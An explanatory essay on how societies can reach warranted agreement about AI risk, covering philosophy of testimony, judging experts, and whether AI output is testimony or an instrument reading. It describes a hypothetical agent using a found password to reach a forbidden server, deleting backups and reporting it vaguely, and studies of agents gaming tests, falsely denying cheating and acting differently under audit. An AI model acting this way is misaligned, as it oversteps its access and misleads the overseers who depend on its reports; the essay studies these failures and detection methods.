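# How societies could agree on facts about AI risk when evidence is mediated by AI

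## What does it mean to agree on facts about AI risk?

AI risk is the possibility that artificial intelligence systems will do harm because people misuse them, they malfunction, or their spread disrupts society. Governments have tried to establish a common account of it since the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in 2023. That summit led to the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote the second edition with guidance from more than 100 experts, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations.

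Almost nobody can check claims about AI risk directly. A legislator may want to know whether a model can find security holes in software. A voter may hear that an AI agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line) broke into a company's servers. Both depend on what other people report, and more and more of those reports pass through AI systems. So we need to know when beliefs based on such reports are justified, and whether people who distrust one another could come to share them for good reasons.

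### Testimony and warranted belief

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean anyone telling others that something is so, as a source of belief. People know their own dates of birth through testimony, along with nearly everything they know about history and medicine.

A belief is warranted if a person holds it on good enough grounds, whether or not it is true. David Hume, in *Of Miracles* (1748), mentions an Indian prince who refused to believe the first reports of frost. Hume thought the prince "reasoned justly", since the reports resembled nothing in his experience. His disbelief was warranted, even though it was false. Someone who decides by a coin toss that a model is dangerous, and happens to be right, has a true belief without warrant.

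Philosophers disagree about what a hearer needs before she may believe a speaker. Hume held that people trust witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and they infer that the present report probably does too. He thought they should trust witnesses less when the witnesses contradict one another, are few, or "have an interest in what they affirm". Such views are called reductionism because they reduce trust in testimony to perception, memory and inference. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* credits the term to the philosopher C. A. J. Coady, who opposed the view.

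Thomas Reid, writing in 1764, thought that trust comes before experience. He argued that small children trust most, whereas they would trust least if people learned to trust by reasoning. Experience then teaches them when not to trust. Reid concluded that people are naturally disposed to speak the truth and to believe what they hear. He thought that even great liars tell the truth a hundred times for every lie. His successors, the anti-reductionists, hold that a hearer may believe a speaker unless she has some reason for doubt.

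Coady defends that side partly by arguing that a person could not confirm for herself that testimony is generally reliable. She would have to compare a great many reports with the facts, and nobody has the time. If she asked others to confirm the reports, she would be relying on testimony, which is what she set out to check. Coady also argues that people could not communicate unless many of their beliefs were true. *Against Coady on Hume on Testimony* examines this argument in Hume's defence.

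Elizabeth Fricker (1994) argued in *Against Gullibility* that hearers don't need to verify testimony as a whole, which she granted is impossible. They need grounds for trusting a particular speaker about a particular statement, and they can often get them. Fricker divides trustworthiness into sincerity and competence, where a competent speaker is one whose sincere assertion on the point would be true. Hearers may assume that a speaker is sincere, provided they stay alert for signs of duplicity. They may also assume competence on everyday matters, such as what the speaker had for breakfast or where she works. On subjects where people are often wrong, hearers need specific knowledge of the speaker's abilities and circumstances to judge her competent.

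Critics think this kind of reductionism sets too high a standard. A three-year-old has no independent grounds for trusting a parent, and a tourist has hardly any for trusting a stranger's directions to the hotel, yet both seem justified. Some philosophers also cite findings from social psychology that adults are poor at spotting false statements, so watching a speaker closely may achieve little. Anti-reductionism seems too lenient, since it appears to permit belief in any anonymous blogger whom the reader has no particular reason to doubt. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* covers these objections and several hybrid views, including one under which adults need positive reasons but children don't.

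The disagreement between Hume and Reid matters less than it might seem for claims about AI risk, because in practice both views require the hearer to look for positive reasons to trust a speaker. Reid lets hearers trust testimony by default, but only until they have a reason to doubt it. They have plenty of reasons here, since many of the speakers are companies with products to sell or campaigners with a cause, and informed people have often been wrong about what AI could do. Hearers then need some other basis for trust. Reid's own list of what makes testimony strong (many witnesses, with nothing at stake and no chance to agree on a story beforehand) is close to the reverse of Hume's grounds for suspicion.

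Signs that a source is untrustworthy are harder to find here than in Fricker's examples. Fricker expects insincerity to show in a speaker's manner, but readers of a technical report, or of a chatbot's summary of one, have no manner to observe. They have to judge by other things, such as track records and conflicts of interest.

### Agreement and warranted agreement

Suppose everyone in a country believes that a certain AI model cannot help anyone build a biological weapon, and they all got this belief, directly or indirectly, from a single statement by the company that built it. Their agreement is no better evidence for the claim than the statement itself. Agreement is warranted when everyone who shares a belief has good grounds for it.

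Agreement among many sources adds evidence only to the extent that the sources are independent, meaning that their errors have no common cause. Three newspapers that quote the same press release count as one source. People who have seen different evidence may also disagree, and each may be justified in their view.

A group can go wrong by sharing information too freely. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's entry on social epistemology describes Kevin Zollman's work on networks of inquirers. When every member can see all the evidence, opinions converge and the group may drop a promising hypothesis too early. When information travels less freely, some members keep pursuing ideas that others have given up, and the group is more likely to reach the truth. A public that learns about AI from the same two or three chatbots could also converge and drop promising hypotheses too early.

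Private agreement may also not be enough for collective action. The same encyclopedia distinguishes mutual knowledge, where each member of a group knows something, from common knowledge, where each also knows that the others know it. Two governments might separately conclude that a model is dangerous and still do nothing, because each thinks the other is unconvinced.

### Facts, forecasts and values

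Arguments about AI risk often combine several questions. Some are factual: what a model did on a given occasion, what it can do, and how often it does it. Each of these needs different evidence. A good record can settle what the model did. One success is enough to show that it can do a task, but repeated failures may only show that the testers gave it poor tools or instructions. Establishing how often it does something requires a count, the number of trials, and some reason to think the trials resemble ordinary use.

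A forecast, such as one that later models will escape human control, can be well or poorly supported, but nobody can check it until the time comes. Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence on AI risk as uneven for this reason. Harms from AI-generated media and weaknesses in cybersecurity have robust empirical support, while the case for risks from future capabilities rests on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) argues that policymakers should use prediction, simulation and historical comparison as well as observed harm. It also notes that experts disagree about how likely the severe harms are.

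People who agree on the facts about a risk can still make different value judgements about how much risk is acceptable and who should bear it. Let *p* be the probability that a harm will occur if nobody acts, *H* how bad it would be, and *C* the cost of preventing it. If prevention works completely, acting is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or when *p* is greater than *C*/*H*. Suppose two legislators both put *p* at 10 percent. One thinks the harm would be 50 times as bad as the cost of prevention, so she would act at anything above 2 percent and votes in favour. The other thinks it would be 5 times as bad, so he would act only above 20 percent and votes against.

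Opinion polls tend to mix disagreements about facts with disagreements about values. In a 2023 survey of 1,500 Californians that Bommasani and colleagues cite, 31 percent said they were worried about generative AI, 17 percent pessimistic, 27 percent optimistic and 11 percent excited. The public was divided, but the figures don't show whether people disagreed about what the technology does or cared about different things.

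The difference between factual and moral questions also affects what one person can take on another's word. Some philosophers, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Epistemological Problems of Testimony* call pessimists, think there is something wrong with relying on anyone's word about moral questions, while optimists see no special difficulty. A citizen can side with the pessimists and still accept an engineer's word on what a model did. The *International AI Safety Report* follows a similar division and makes no specific policy recommendations.

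### Where AI enters the evidence chain

An evidence chain is the series of steps by which an event becomes a public belief. People have long worried about how reliable such chains are. Hume begins "Of Miracles" with Dr Tillotson's argument that the apostles' evidence must have weakened in passing to their disciples. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Muslim scholars accepted a hadith, a report of something Muhammad said or did, only after verifying that each person in the chain back to him was an honest and reliable memoriser.

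AI-mediated evidence is evidence that an AI system produced, selected, analysed or summarised before people saw it. AI can have four roles in this process. It can be the subject of study, as when researchers test a model, though some models behave differently when they recognise a test. It can create the record by writing the log or the explanation of what it did. It can analyse the record and pick out what seems important. And it can tell people what happened, as a chatbot does. The investigation of the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, relied on AI in more than one of these roles.

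In a hypothetical case, a hospital group hires a software company whose AI agent maintains the group's billing system. One night, while following instructions to speed up a slow database, the agent finds an administrator's password in an old file. It uses the password to enter a server outside its assigned area and deletes backup copies there to free space, but no patient data leaves the building.

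The chain from the incident to public belief begins with a record of what the agent did. Software logs the agent's commands on the billing system but not on the other server, and the agent's closing note reads "cleared redundant files". That note can mislead people even if nobody intended to deceive them. If no one notices that the backups are gone, the public never forms any belief about the incident.

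Suppose someone does miss them. The company gives its nine hours of logs to an analysis agent, an AI agent that reads and summarises records for investigators. The analysis agent marks twelve passages, and the staff read those. It may have overlooked a thirteenth, or described an event that never happened; Bengio and colleagues list fabricated information among the known failures of current systems. The staff may accept its count without checking further, a habit known as automation bias. If the analysis agent runs on the same model as the maintenance agent, it may also treat the maintenance agent's phrase "redundant files" as ordinary.

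The company then publishes two pages stating that its agent exceeded its permissions "in a single case". Readers will take this to mean that it happened once. The company knows only that it found one case in the logs it searched, and it wants to keep its customers. A reporter on a deadline bases a story on the two pages, headlined "AI hacks hospital", and other outlets copy it. A week later a voter asks a chatbot whether AI is attacking hospitals. The chatbot combines the story with an unrelated theft of patient records and answers yes. She ends up believing that AI systems often break into hospitals and steal medical files.

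Her belief includes a theft that didn't happen and leaves out the deleted backups, which were the real damage. It also turns a claim about one night into a claim about how often this happens, for which nobody in the chain had any evidence. Yet she may have done nothing foolish.

Small errors add up over a chain this long. Six steps separate the event from her belief: the log, the analysis, the company's report, the news story, the chatbot's answer and her own reading of it. If each step were accurate 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, and no later step corrected an earlier mistake, the account would get through all six without error about 74 percent of the time. If the same model performs two of the steps, it may make mistakes at both on the same occasions. Fewer accounts might then contain errors, but the second step would be less likely to catch mistakes made in the first.

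Anyone who doubts the result can check the evidence behind it. The voter can read the company's two pages, a journalist can ask for the logs, and an outside investigator can examine the server. Each check takes more time and access than the one before.

### The evidence dilemma

Policymakers tend to lack time because AI capabilities change quickly, while evidence about their effects is slow to appear and hard to assess. They face what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act early, they risk adopting measures that do not work or that do harm, and that are then difficult to remove, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave society exposed. The *International AI Safety Report* is an example of the lag in evidence. It draws on evidence published before December 2025, and AI companies have since replaced the models it describes with stronger ones.

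In the hospital case, a health minister who banned AI agents on the morning of the headline would be acting on a garbled account, but waiting for an outside examination of the server might take months, while other hospitals kept running the same agent. AI companies faced a similar choice in 2025, when their tests could not rule out that new models would help novices develop biological weapons. Several released the models with additional safeguards, even though they had no proof that the danger was real.

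Better evidence would ease the dilemma, and policy can help produce it. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measures to do this, including disclosure rules for companies, whistleblower protections, and systems for reporting harmful events after a model's release. In the arithmetic above, a duty to report incidents has a much lower *C* than a ban. If it prevents even a modest share of the harm, a government can justify it at a probability too low to justify the ban.

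## How can a non-expert judge which experts to believe?

A legislator deciding whether to prevent a harm needs some estimate of how likely it is. Few legislators could produce one for AI themselves, so they ask experts, who give conflicting answers. Socrates raises this old difficulty in Plato's *Charmides*, when he wonders whether a man can tell a real doctor from an impostor.

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence for them, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He also believed relativity physics was correct, though he had struggled with first-year calculus and could not read the books that supported it. Hardwig concluded that a layperson can have good reasons to believe something without having any evidence for it, as long as she has good reasons to believe that an expert has good reasons to believe it.

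Experts, too, often have to rely on claims they cannot check themselves. Hardwig's example is a 99-author physics paper on charmed particles, a short-lived kind of subatomic particle. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data. Groups in five places then measured 300,000 events to find the 47 they were looking for. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. All 99 were experimentalists, so none could have made the changes to theory that the result might require. A researcher who tests whether an AI model can break into a computer network likewise relies on the engineers who built the practice network, and on the company's word about which version of the model she is testing.

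Hardwig concluded that it is sometimes irrational to think for oneself. A patient who reads up on her symptoms and diagnoses herself will usually do worse than her doctor. She may raise objections, but only someone with the doctor's training can judge whether they are good ones. If she asks other doctors about him, she is relying on even more experts. Hardwig allowed that she could refuse to defer if she had reason to think the expert was biased or dishonest. But when the best experts disagree, he thought she must suspend belief or settle the matter on a basis she admits is not rational.

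Almassi (2007), in *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, disputes Hardwig's claim that people who rely on experts have no evidence. A simple argument for Almassi's view is that if engineers condemn bridges more often when the bridges are unsafe, an engineer's warning is evidence about the bridge, even to someone who knows nothing about engineering. The strength of this evidence depends on the engineer, and a layperson may be able to learn something about her.

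### Judging people instead of claims

In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asked whether a novice can have good grounds for believing one expert over another when the two disagree, while remaining a novice. He compared the novice to a juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses. The juror did not see the crime but can find out whether each witness was there and how well each one sees. Goldman thought a novice might look at five things: the experts' arguments, how many other experts agree with them, how they are rated by qualified judges (including through degrees and licences), their interests and biases, and their track records.

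Goldman uses "expert" mainly to mean someone who holds a substantial body of true beliefs about a subject and has the skill to answer new questions about it, regardless of reputation. He also allows a weaker sense, in which an expert knows the existing evidence and what the leading researchers think of it, even if her own conclusions are wrong. On some questions about AI risk, such as whether people will keep control of much more capable systems, there may be plenty of experts in the weaker sense but none that anyone could identify in the stronger one.

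In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011), Elizabeth Anderson wanted to show that citizens can responsibly support policies that depend on science they don't understand. She proposed that they assess a speaker's expertise, honesty and "epistemic responsibility", meaning a willingness to answer evidence and objections from other inquirers. She held that anyone with a high-school education and web access can do this.

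### Arguments

Novices can rarely judge an expert's argument directly, since they can't tell whether its technical premises are true or how strongly those premises support the conclusion. Goldman thought they could still learn something from watching experts debate. If one expert answers all of her opponent's points and the opponent doesn't answer hers, she probably knows more about the subject. Goldman put less weight on quick, smooth replies, because a lawyer can coach a witness to give them.

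Anderson illustrates the same test with a dispute about evolution. A denier says that no fossils show one species changing into another. A paleontologist describes a series of fossils that leads from a four-legged land animal to modern whales, and the denier repeats that no such fossils exist. Even someone who knows nothing about whales can see that the denier has not addressed the paleontologist's evidence.

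The same method works on some disputes about AI. Suppose one expert says a model broke into a server unaided, and another says the testers had left the password in a file. A novice who can't read the code can still notice whether the first expert ever mentions the password.

Neil Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, objects that this test favours good debaters. An industry lobbyist with prepared answers will outshine a real expert who is not also a skilled debater. Even if Levy is right, the audience still has reason to doubt a speaker who ignores a plain rebuttal, though one who answers it may only be well prepared. Now that AI systems can write a fluent rebuttal to almost anything, a fluent written reply is even weaker evidence that its author knows the subject.

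### Agreement

Agreement among more experts does not always make a view more likely to be true, though most people would give it more weight. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Once a novice knows the guru's opinion, hearing that a thousand followers agree gives her no further evidence that it is true.

Goldman showed this with probabilities, and the calculation is easiest to follow in odds. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how much more probable it is if a claim is true than if the claim is false. When a person hears from three sources, she multiplies her starting odds by the ratio for each:

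new odds = starting odds × *L*₁ × *L*₂ × *L*₃

The ratio for the second source depends on what the first has said. It is the probability that the second source agrees with the first if the claim is true, divided by the probability that it agrees if the claim is false.

Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 20 percent chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that a certain model can find and exploit a flaw in a bank's software without human help. Three experts then tell her that it can. Each would say so 80 percent of the time if the claim were true and 20 percent of the time if it were false, a likelihood ratio of 4. If the experts are independent, her odds become ¼ × 4 × 4 × 4, or 16 to 1, and she should be about 94 percent confident.

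Now suppose the second and third experts are repeating the first. They would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, so each of their statements has a likelihood ratio of 1. Her odds are ¼ × 4 × 1 × 1, or 1 to 1, so she should be only 50 percent confident even though she has heard the same three statements.

The second expert's agreement can add nothing even if he is not a slavish follower. If he would agree with the first expert 40 percent of the time whether the claim was true or false, his ratio is still 1. His agreement adds evidence only if he is more likely to agree when the first expert is right than when she is wrong. He might have run his own experiment, or started from her reasoning and looked hard for mistakes in it. If each of the two later experts would agree 90 percent of the time if the claim were true and 60 percent if it were false, each has a ratio of 1.5, and the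 legislator ends with odds of 2.25 to 1, or a probability of 69 percent.

A minority of experts can therefore outweigh a majority. Suppose five experts who all rely on one study support a claim, and two who worked separately reject it. If the study has a ratio of 4 and each dissenter has a ratio of ¼, the combined ratio is 4 × ¼ × ¼, or ¼, so the novice should become more doubtful of the claim even though most of the experts support it.

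When a non-expert can't trace where experts got their views, she has to decide whether to treat those views as independent. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to Goldman that she may do so until she has evidence that they aren't. Goldman disagreed, because people in one field often take their views from the same third person. His concern is especially relevant to AI risk, because many researchers study the same few leading models, and many use the same public tests and data. If a test has a flaw that makes a model look more dangerous than it is, ten teams that run it will all reach the same wrong conclusion.

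Levy thinks novices can't judge whether experts rely on one another too much. All scientists have to rely on others' work, and it takes knowledge of a field to say how much reliance is healthy there. Climate contrarians exploit this difficulty by dismissing the consensus as groupthink. Levy is probably right that an outsider can't assess how a whole field forms its opinions. But often she only needs to know whether a second team ran its own tests or quoted the first team's results, and a decent report will include that.

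Anderson advises citizens to accept a claim once a large majority of diverse, trustworthy experts have converged on it, and to suspend judgement until then. Citizens can check for convergence in literature reviews, surveys of experts, or statements by leading scientific bodies. The *International AI Safety Report* is close to such a statement, but it records disagreement on the most severe risks, so under Anderson's advice citizens would suspend judgement on those questions.

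A legislator can decide how to vote without judging which expert is right. Suppose she would vote for a measure if the risk it addresses were above 2 percent, and the credible experts she consults put that risk at 3, 10 and 40 percent. She can vote for it without choosing among them. If her threshold were 20 percent, their disagreement would matter and she would have to look further.

### Credentials

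Goldman treats a degree or licence as another form of agreement, since established experts grant it to people who have mastered what those experts consider fundamental. Anderson ranks speakers on eight levels, from laypeople at the bottom to leaders of the field at the top. Scientists with doctorates in other fields rank below those trained in the field. She gives much more weight to the top three levels, the lowest of which is for scientists who regularly publish peer-reviewed research on the subject.

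This ladder worked well for climate science but works less well for AI, where people at the top disagree. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio, who leads the *International AI Safety Report*, have since warned that AI could threaten human survival, while LeCun has dismissed such fears. Levy observes that lasting disputes generally have top experts on both sides. Even the campaign to cast doubt on climate science had an ally in Frederick Seitz, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences.

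It is also unclear which field's credentials should count. Whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon depends partly on how the model works and partly on how hard the laboratory steps are, and an award for work on neural networks doesn't qualify anyone to judge the laboratory steps. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when an expert judges questions outside her field. During the Covid-19 pandemic, economists and epidemiologists disputed whose expertise should guide decisions on lockdowns, and Levy doubts that a novice could have settled that dispute. A legislator can at least divide a question about AI into parts and ask a microbiologist about the laboratory steps.

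Anderson also counts it against scientists if they avoid peer review or go to the press before making their case to other experts. AI researchers routinely do both, because journals are slow and a model may be out of date before a review is finished. Since nearly all of them fail this test, it can't separate the good experts from the bad ones. Her related criterion, that scientists share their data and methods unless they have a good reason not to, is more useful. But a researcher who withholds the details of a dangerous experiment may have a very good reason or may be hiding a weak result.

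### Interests

If two experts disagree and only one has a reason to mislead, Goldman thinks a novice should trust the other more. A novice can often find out who pays an expert even when she can't follow the research. Goldman cites a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of nonprofit-sponsored studies reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. These figures give readers a reason to discount favourable results from company-sponsored studies, though they don't prove that anyone slanted a result, because the companies may have chosen to study better drugs.

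A conflict of interest weakens an expert's statements less when they go against that interest. For example, an expert whose employer profits if a product is safe might call it safe 95 percent of the time when it is and 80 percent of the time when it isn't. Her reassurance would then have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, meaning she is about 1.2 times as likely to give it when the product is safe as when it isn't. She would call the product unsafe 20 percent of the time when it is unsafe and 5 percent of the time when it is safe, so her warning would have a ratio of 4.

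Almost everyone in debates about AI risk has some stake in the outcome. Companies want to sell their models, safety researchers may depend on donors who already worry about AI, and sceptics have reputations to protect. Goldman warned that all the experts in a field may exaggerate their findings to attract money, in which case their agreement won't reveal the problem. Alexander Guerrero calls such situations "strategic expertise" and asks what a layperson should think when every available expert may have a bias or aims that conflict with hers.

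Levy argues that novices can't compare interests of this kind. Climate contrarians accuse scientists of chasing grants, and scientists do need grants, so an outsider would have to know how each kind of pressure affects research. It is easier to judge whether an interest favors a particular claim. A safety researcher who reports that a feared capability was absent speaks against her apparent interest, as does a company engineer who reports that it was present. A novice can give both reports extra weight without working out which group is more biased overall.

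### Track records

Goldman considered past success the best evidence a novice is likely to get. Novices can sometimes recognise success without expertise, because anyone may later be able to check a claim that only experts can assess today. In 2000, few people could say whether there would be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone in the city will be able to look up and see whether there is one. Similarly, a car owner who can't diagnose a fault can tell whether the engine starts after the repair. Once novices have verified a few experts this way, those experts can vouch for others and train new ones.

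Some claims about AI can be checked quickly. If an expert predicts that a model will complete a certain programming task unaided within a year, people can see a year later whether one did. But a short record can mislead. Someone who answers ten yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin has about a 5 percent chance of getting at least eight right. Among 200 commentators who toss coins, about 11 will do that well, and journalists may then interview those 11 as skilled forecasters. Goldman's best cases are harder to explain by luck because they have so many possible answers, as when a doctor picks the right medicine from tens of thousands.

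A good record on one question may also be weak evidence of reliability on another. Forecasting what models can do is a different skill from forecasting how much harm people will do with them, and nobody has a record of predicting AI catastrophes. Even past cases can be hard to score. If experts warn that a model will help novices make weapons and the company then adds safeguards, the absence of an attack could mean that the experts were wrong or that the safeguards worked. Levy makes a similar point about lockdowns, whose effects researchers still dispute years later. He adds that when records are clear, people use them and the dispute ends, so the disputes that last tend to be ones that records can't settle.

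### Fields that outsiders cannot test

In *Cognitive Islands and Runaway Echo Chambers*, C. Thi Nguyen extends the idea of a track record to whole fields. He calls a field "obvious" if an ordinary adult can recognise its successes. Planes rarely crash, so passengers have reason to trust aeronautical engineers as a body, and therefore the licences the profession gives its members. A "subtle" field, such as number theory, offers no such test, and Nguyen says he couldn't tell a good proof there from mechanically generated garbage.

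Outsiders can still check a subtle field if an obvious one depends on it. Few people can assess particle physics, but nuclear engineers rely on it, and anyone can see that reactors run. Nguyen calls a subtle field with no connection to an obvious one a cognitive island, where only experts can recognise other experts. His most likely examples are morality and aesthetics. He suggests the term "cognitive swamp" for fields such as high-end finance before the mortgage crash, where tests exist but are so obscure that, for a time, outsiders can identify experts no better than they could on an island.

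Research on AI risk, which Nguyen does not discuss, seems to include both obvious fields and swamps. Software security is a fairly obvious field, since a novice can watch someone check whether a model got into a test server. Whether a model that behaves well today would lead to a safe successor is much closer to a swamp, because experts disagree about how far experiments on present models apply to future ones. A novice who has seen a researcher proved right about security flaws has therefore learned only a little about whether to believe her on long-term control.

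The philosopher Michael Cholbi argued that only non-experts need moral advice, and that they can't tell who is qualified to give it. Nguyen replies that most people who seek advice already know something about the subject. A trained musician asks other musicians for recommendations, and can recognise that one of them regularly hears things he has missed. A legislative aide who once worked as a programmer is in a similar position with AI. She couldn't test a model herself, but she might notice that one adviser keeps raising problems that turn out to be real when she thinks them through.

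Partial expertise helps a non-expert only if it is mostly sound. Someone who starts with badly mistaken views will pick advisers who share them, and may end up in what Nguyen calls a runaway echo chamber without being lazy or dishonest. On his account, people who distrust one another and want to settle a dispute also need a way of choosing experts that both sides accept, which he calls a public license. Libertarians and progressives may agree on who counts as an economist and still disagree about which economists to trust. Nguyen thinks no public license is possible on a true cognitive island as long as people disagree substantially.

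### What if people already trust the wrong sources?

Anderson used global warming to test her claim about laypeople. She started with the Wikipedia article that came up first in a web search and followed its links to a survey. In it, 97 percent of climatologists who actively published on climate change agreed that human activity contributed significantly to warming. She also found the Oregon Petition, whose organisers claimed 31,072 signatures from people who rejected this view. *Scientific American* had contacted a sample of 30 signers who claimed doctorates in climate science, and found one active researcher among them. The organisers had circulated the petition with a report formatted to imitate a leading scientific journal, including a false volume number.

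Anderson concluded that ordinary citizens can apply her criteria but that many don't. Between 2006 and 2010, the share of Americans who believed that most scientists thought warming was occurring fell from 65 to 50 percent. She blamed misleading news coverage, the growing separation of people with different politics, and a tendency to judge experts by whether their conclusions suit one's values. In one experiment she cites, Dan Kahan and colleagues showed people climate authors with strong academic credentials. When an author warned of high risk, 89 percent of participants with egalitarian and communitarian values called him a trustworthy expert, compared with 23 percent of those with hierarchical and individualist values. When the author said the risk was low, 51 percent of the first group and 86 percent of the second called him trustworthy.

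Levy's explanation is less flattering to people who think their own side reasons better. He argues that people on both sides check credentials, look for bias and count who agrees, but they start from different sources that they already trust, and each side recognises the credentials that its own institutions endorse. In his view, these criteria can extend trust from old sources to new ones, but they can't help someone who trusts no sources or trusts the wrong ones. Anderson's search would work for someone who trusted Wikipedia, but someone who thought Wikipedia was corrupt would see the results only as confirmation that the corruption had spread.

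Levy (2019), in *Due deference to denialism*, argues that people judge testimony by signs that a speaker is competent and means them well. Once a subject becomes deeply political, making a claim about it can make a speaker seem unreliable to listeners on the other side. Interested parties can also fake the signs, as the petition's organisers did with their imitation journal. Levy calls an environment full of misleading signs polluted, and would rather clean it up than train individuals to choose experts better.

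Levy's objection is weakest when people can see the result of a check for themselves. A person who distrusts every scientific academy can still see that an engine starts, or that an AI model did what an expert predicted it would do by a certain date. Levy would answer that such checks have already settled all the questions they can. That may be true of evolution, which people have argued about since the nineteenth century, but every new AI model raises questions that nobody has had time to check.

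People may not have long to judge which experts to believe before they take sides. In 1998, US Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to believe that global warming was happening, at just under half of each party. By 2008, according to Anderson, 41 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats believed it.

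## Should AI output be treated as testimony or as an instrument reading?

Goldman and Anderson designed their tests for human experts, who have degrees, employers and reputations to lose. AI systems have none of these, yet people now learn a lot about AI from what AI systems write, including accounts of the systems' own conduct.

Suppose a company tells an AI agent to repair a program until it passes a set of tests. The agent can fix the fault, or it can cheat by adding code that recognises the tests and returns the expected answers. When it finishes, it reports, "All tests pass. I did not cheat." If this is testimony, the company's safety team should ask whether the agent is sincere and competent, as Elizabeth Fricker would have them ask about any speaker. If it is more like a thermometer reading, they should ask how often such statements are false.

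### Error rates

*The Inconsistency Critique* (Petruzella, 2026) points out that people check a thermometer's calibration but never its honesty. On the instrument view, a belief based on AI output is warranted if the believer has good grounds to think that such output is rarely wrong in similar conditions. This view doesn't require anyone to settle whether a machine has beliefs or intentions. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (Marchal, Chan and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that an AI system doesn't need to understand the truth as long as it tracks it reliably.

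The safety team could take several hundred finished runs, use the records to identify which ones involved cheating, and count how often the final report disclosed it. But calibration was hard even for thermometers. In *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, Freiman and Miller (2020) retell the philosopher Hasok Chang's history of the instrument. Early thermometers that worked on different principles agreed at 0 and 100 degrees but gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath, and nobody had a correct thermometer to compare them with. Scientists adjusted them for likely causes of error, picked the ones they thought best, and used those to develop the next generation.

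An agent's reports about itself may also be least reliable when they fall between full disclosure and none. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) describes programming tasks in which a test contradicted the written specification, so an agent could pass only by breaking the specification. Many agents that did so disclosed it only in part. Some called the special case that passed the test a "compatibility value" without admitting that it broke the specification. Anyone counting true and false reports would have to decide how to classify these.

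An AI system can also make statements about anything, whereas a fuel gauge indicates one quantity. Freiman (2023) objects in *Analysis of Beliefs Acquired from a Conversational AI* that philosophers' accounts of instruments cover the reliability of the device and the user's senses, but not the content of what a chatbot says. A defender of the instrument view can answer by measuring the error rate for each kind of statement separately. A low error rate on questions about history would then not be evidence that an agent reports accurately on its own work.

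Even a narrow error rate may not carry over to new tasks. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never cheated in 240 runs, and they told the user about the contradictory test in 238. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) compared agents' answers on 97 tasks with records of what the agents had done. It found that Opus and Sonnet models reached their answers without doing the work in about one run in eight. The two studies used different tasks and different definitions of cheating, so a team that relied on the first study's results would have trusted the models too much on the second study's tasks.

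Calibration also fails if behaviour changes with the situation. A thermometer gives the same reading whether or not an inspector is in the room. In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, a cue about an auditor changed what some agents wrote about in their reasoning more than it changed what they did. An error rate measured for such reasoning under audit might therefore be wrong for the same agents working unobserved.

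The team may do better to measure the reliability of a separate check on the agent than the reliability of the agent's own statements. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* tested a detector by planting correct answers in the records. The detector flagged 36 of 38 runs in which nothing the agent had done could have produced the answer, and only 2 of 45 in which the agent's code had produced it. Suppose one run in eight involves cheating, and agents deny cheating in 98 percent of honest runs and 80 percent of dishonest ones. A denial is then about 1.2 times as likely in an honest run as in a dishonest one, and it raises the probability of honesty only from 88 to 90 percent. At the rates in the planting experiment, a clean result from the detector is about 18 times as likely in an honest run and raises that probability to 99 percent. Real cheating may be harder to catch, since the researchers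 planted their answers in runs that the detector had already cleared.

### Someone to answer for the claim

In *The Testimony Gap*, Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue that AI output is not testimony, and that on its own it gives nobody a reason to believe anything. They rely on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats an assertion as an act for which the speaker is responsible. A woman who says the house is on fire commits herself to defending the claim and to acting on it, and others can blame her if she was careless. A two-year-old who says the same thing and shows no sign of leaving isn't asserting it in this sense. Most writers on AI ethics agree that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that, if so, machines can't assert anything.

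Brandom imagines a parrot that squawks "That is red" whenever it sees something red. A listener may infer that something red is nearby, as she might from a light sensor, but she is responsible for the inference. Sparrow and Flenady think AI output is like the squawk. A person can give others a reason to believe the output by vouching for it, which means accepting that she may have to defend it.

This condition seems too strict for private beliefs. A hiker who finds an old thermometer and sees it read zero in melting ice has some reason to believe its next reading, even though nobody has vouched for it. Sparrow and Flenady could reply that the hiker takes responsibility for the reading herself. But then anyone who relies on a machine could meet their condition alone, and the hiker would still need evidence that the thermometer works. Their argument is stronger when someone reports a finding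 to the public, because readers who can't check the machine need a person they can question.

A manufacturer can vouch for an instrument's general reliability without vouching for a particular reading. Freiman and Miller discuss an objection from the philosopher Sanford Goldberg in which a father, Sam, takes his daughter's temperature and reads 38.2 degrees. The makers have vouched that the thermometer is generally reliable, but only Sam is responsible for the belief that his daughter's temperature is 38.2. Likewise, a developer might vouch that its agent rarely cheats, but nobody has vouched for the agent's statement "I did not cheat" about a particular run until someone examines the record of that run.

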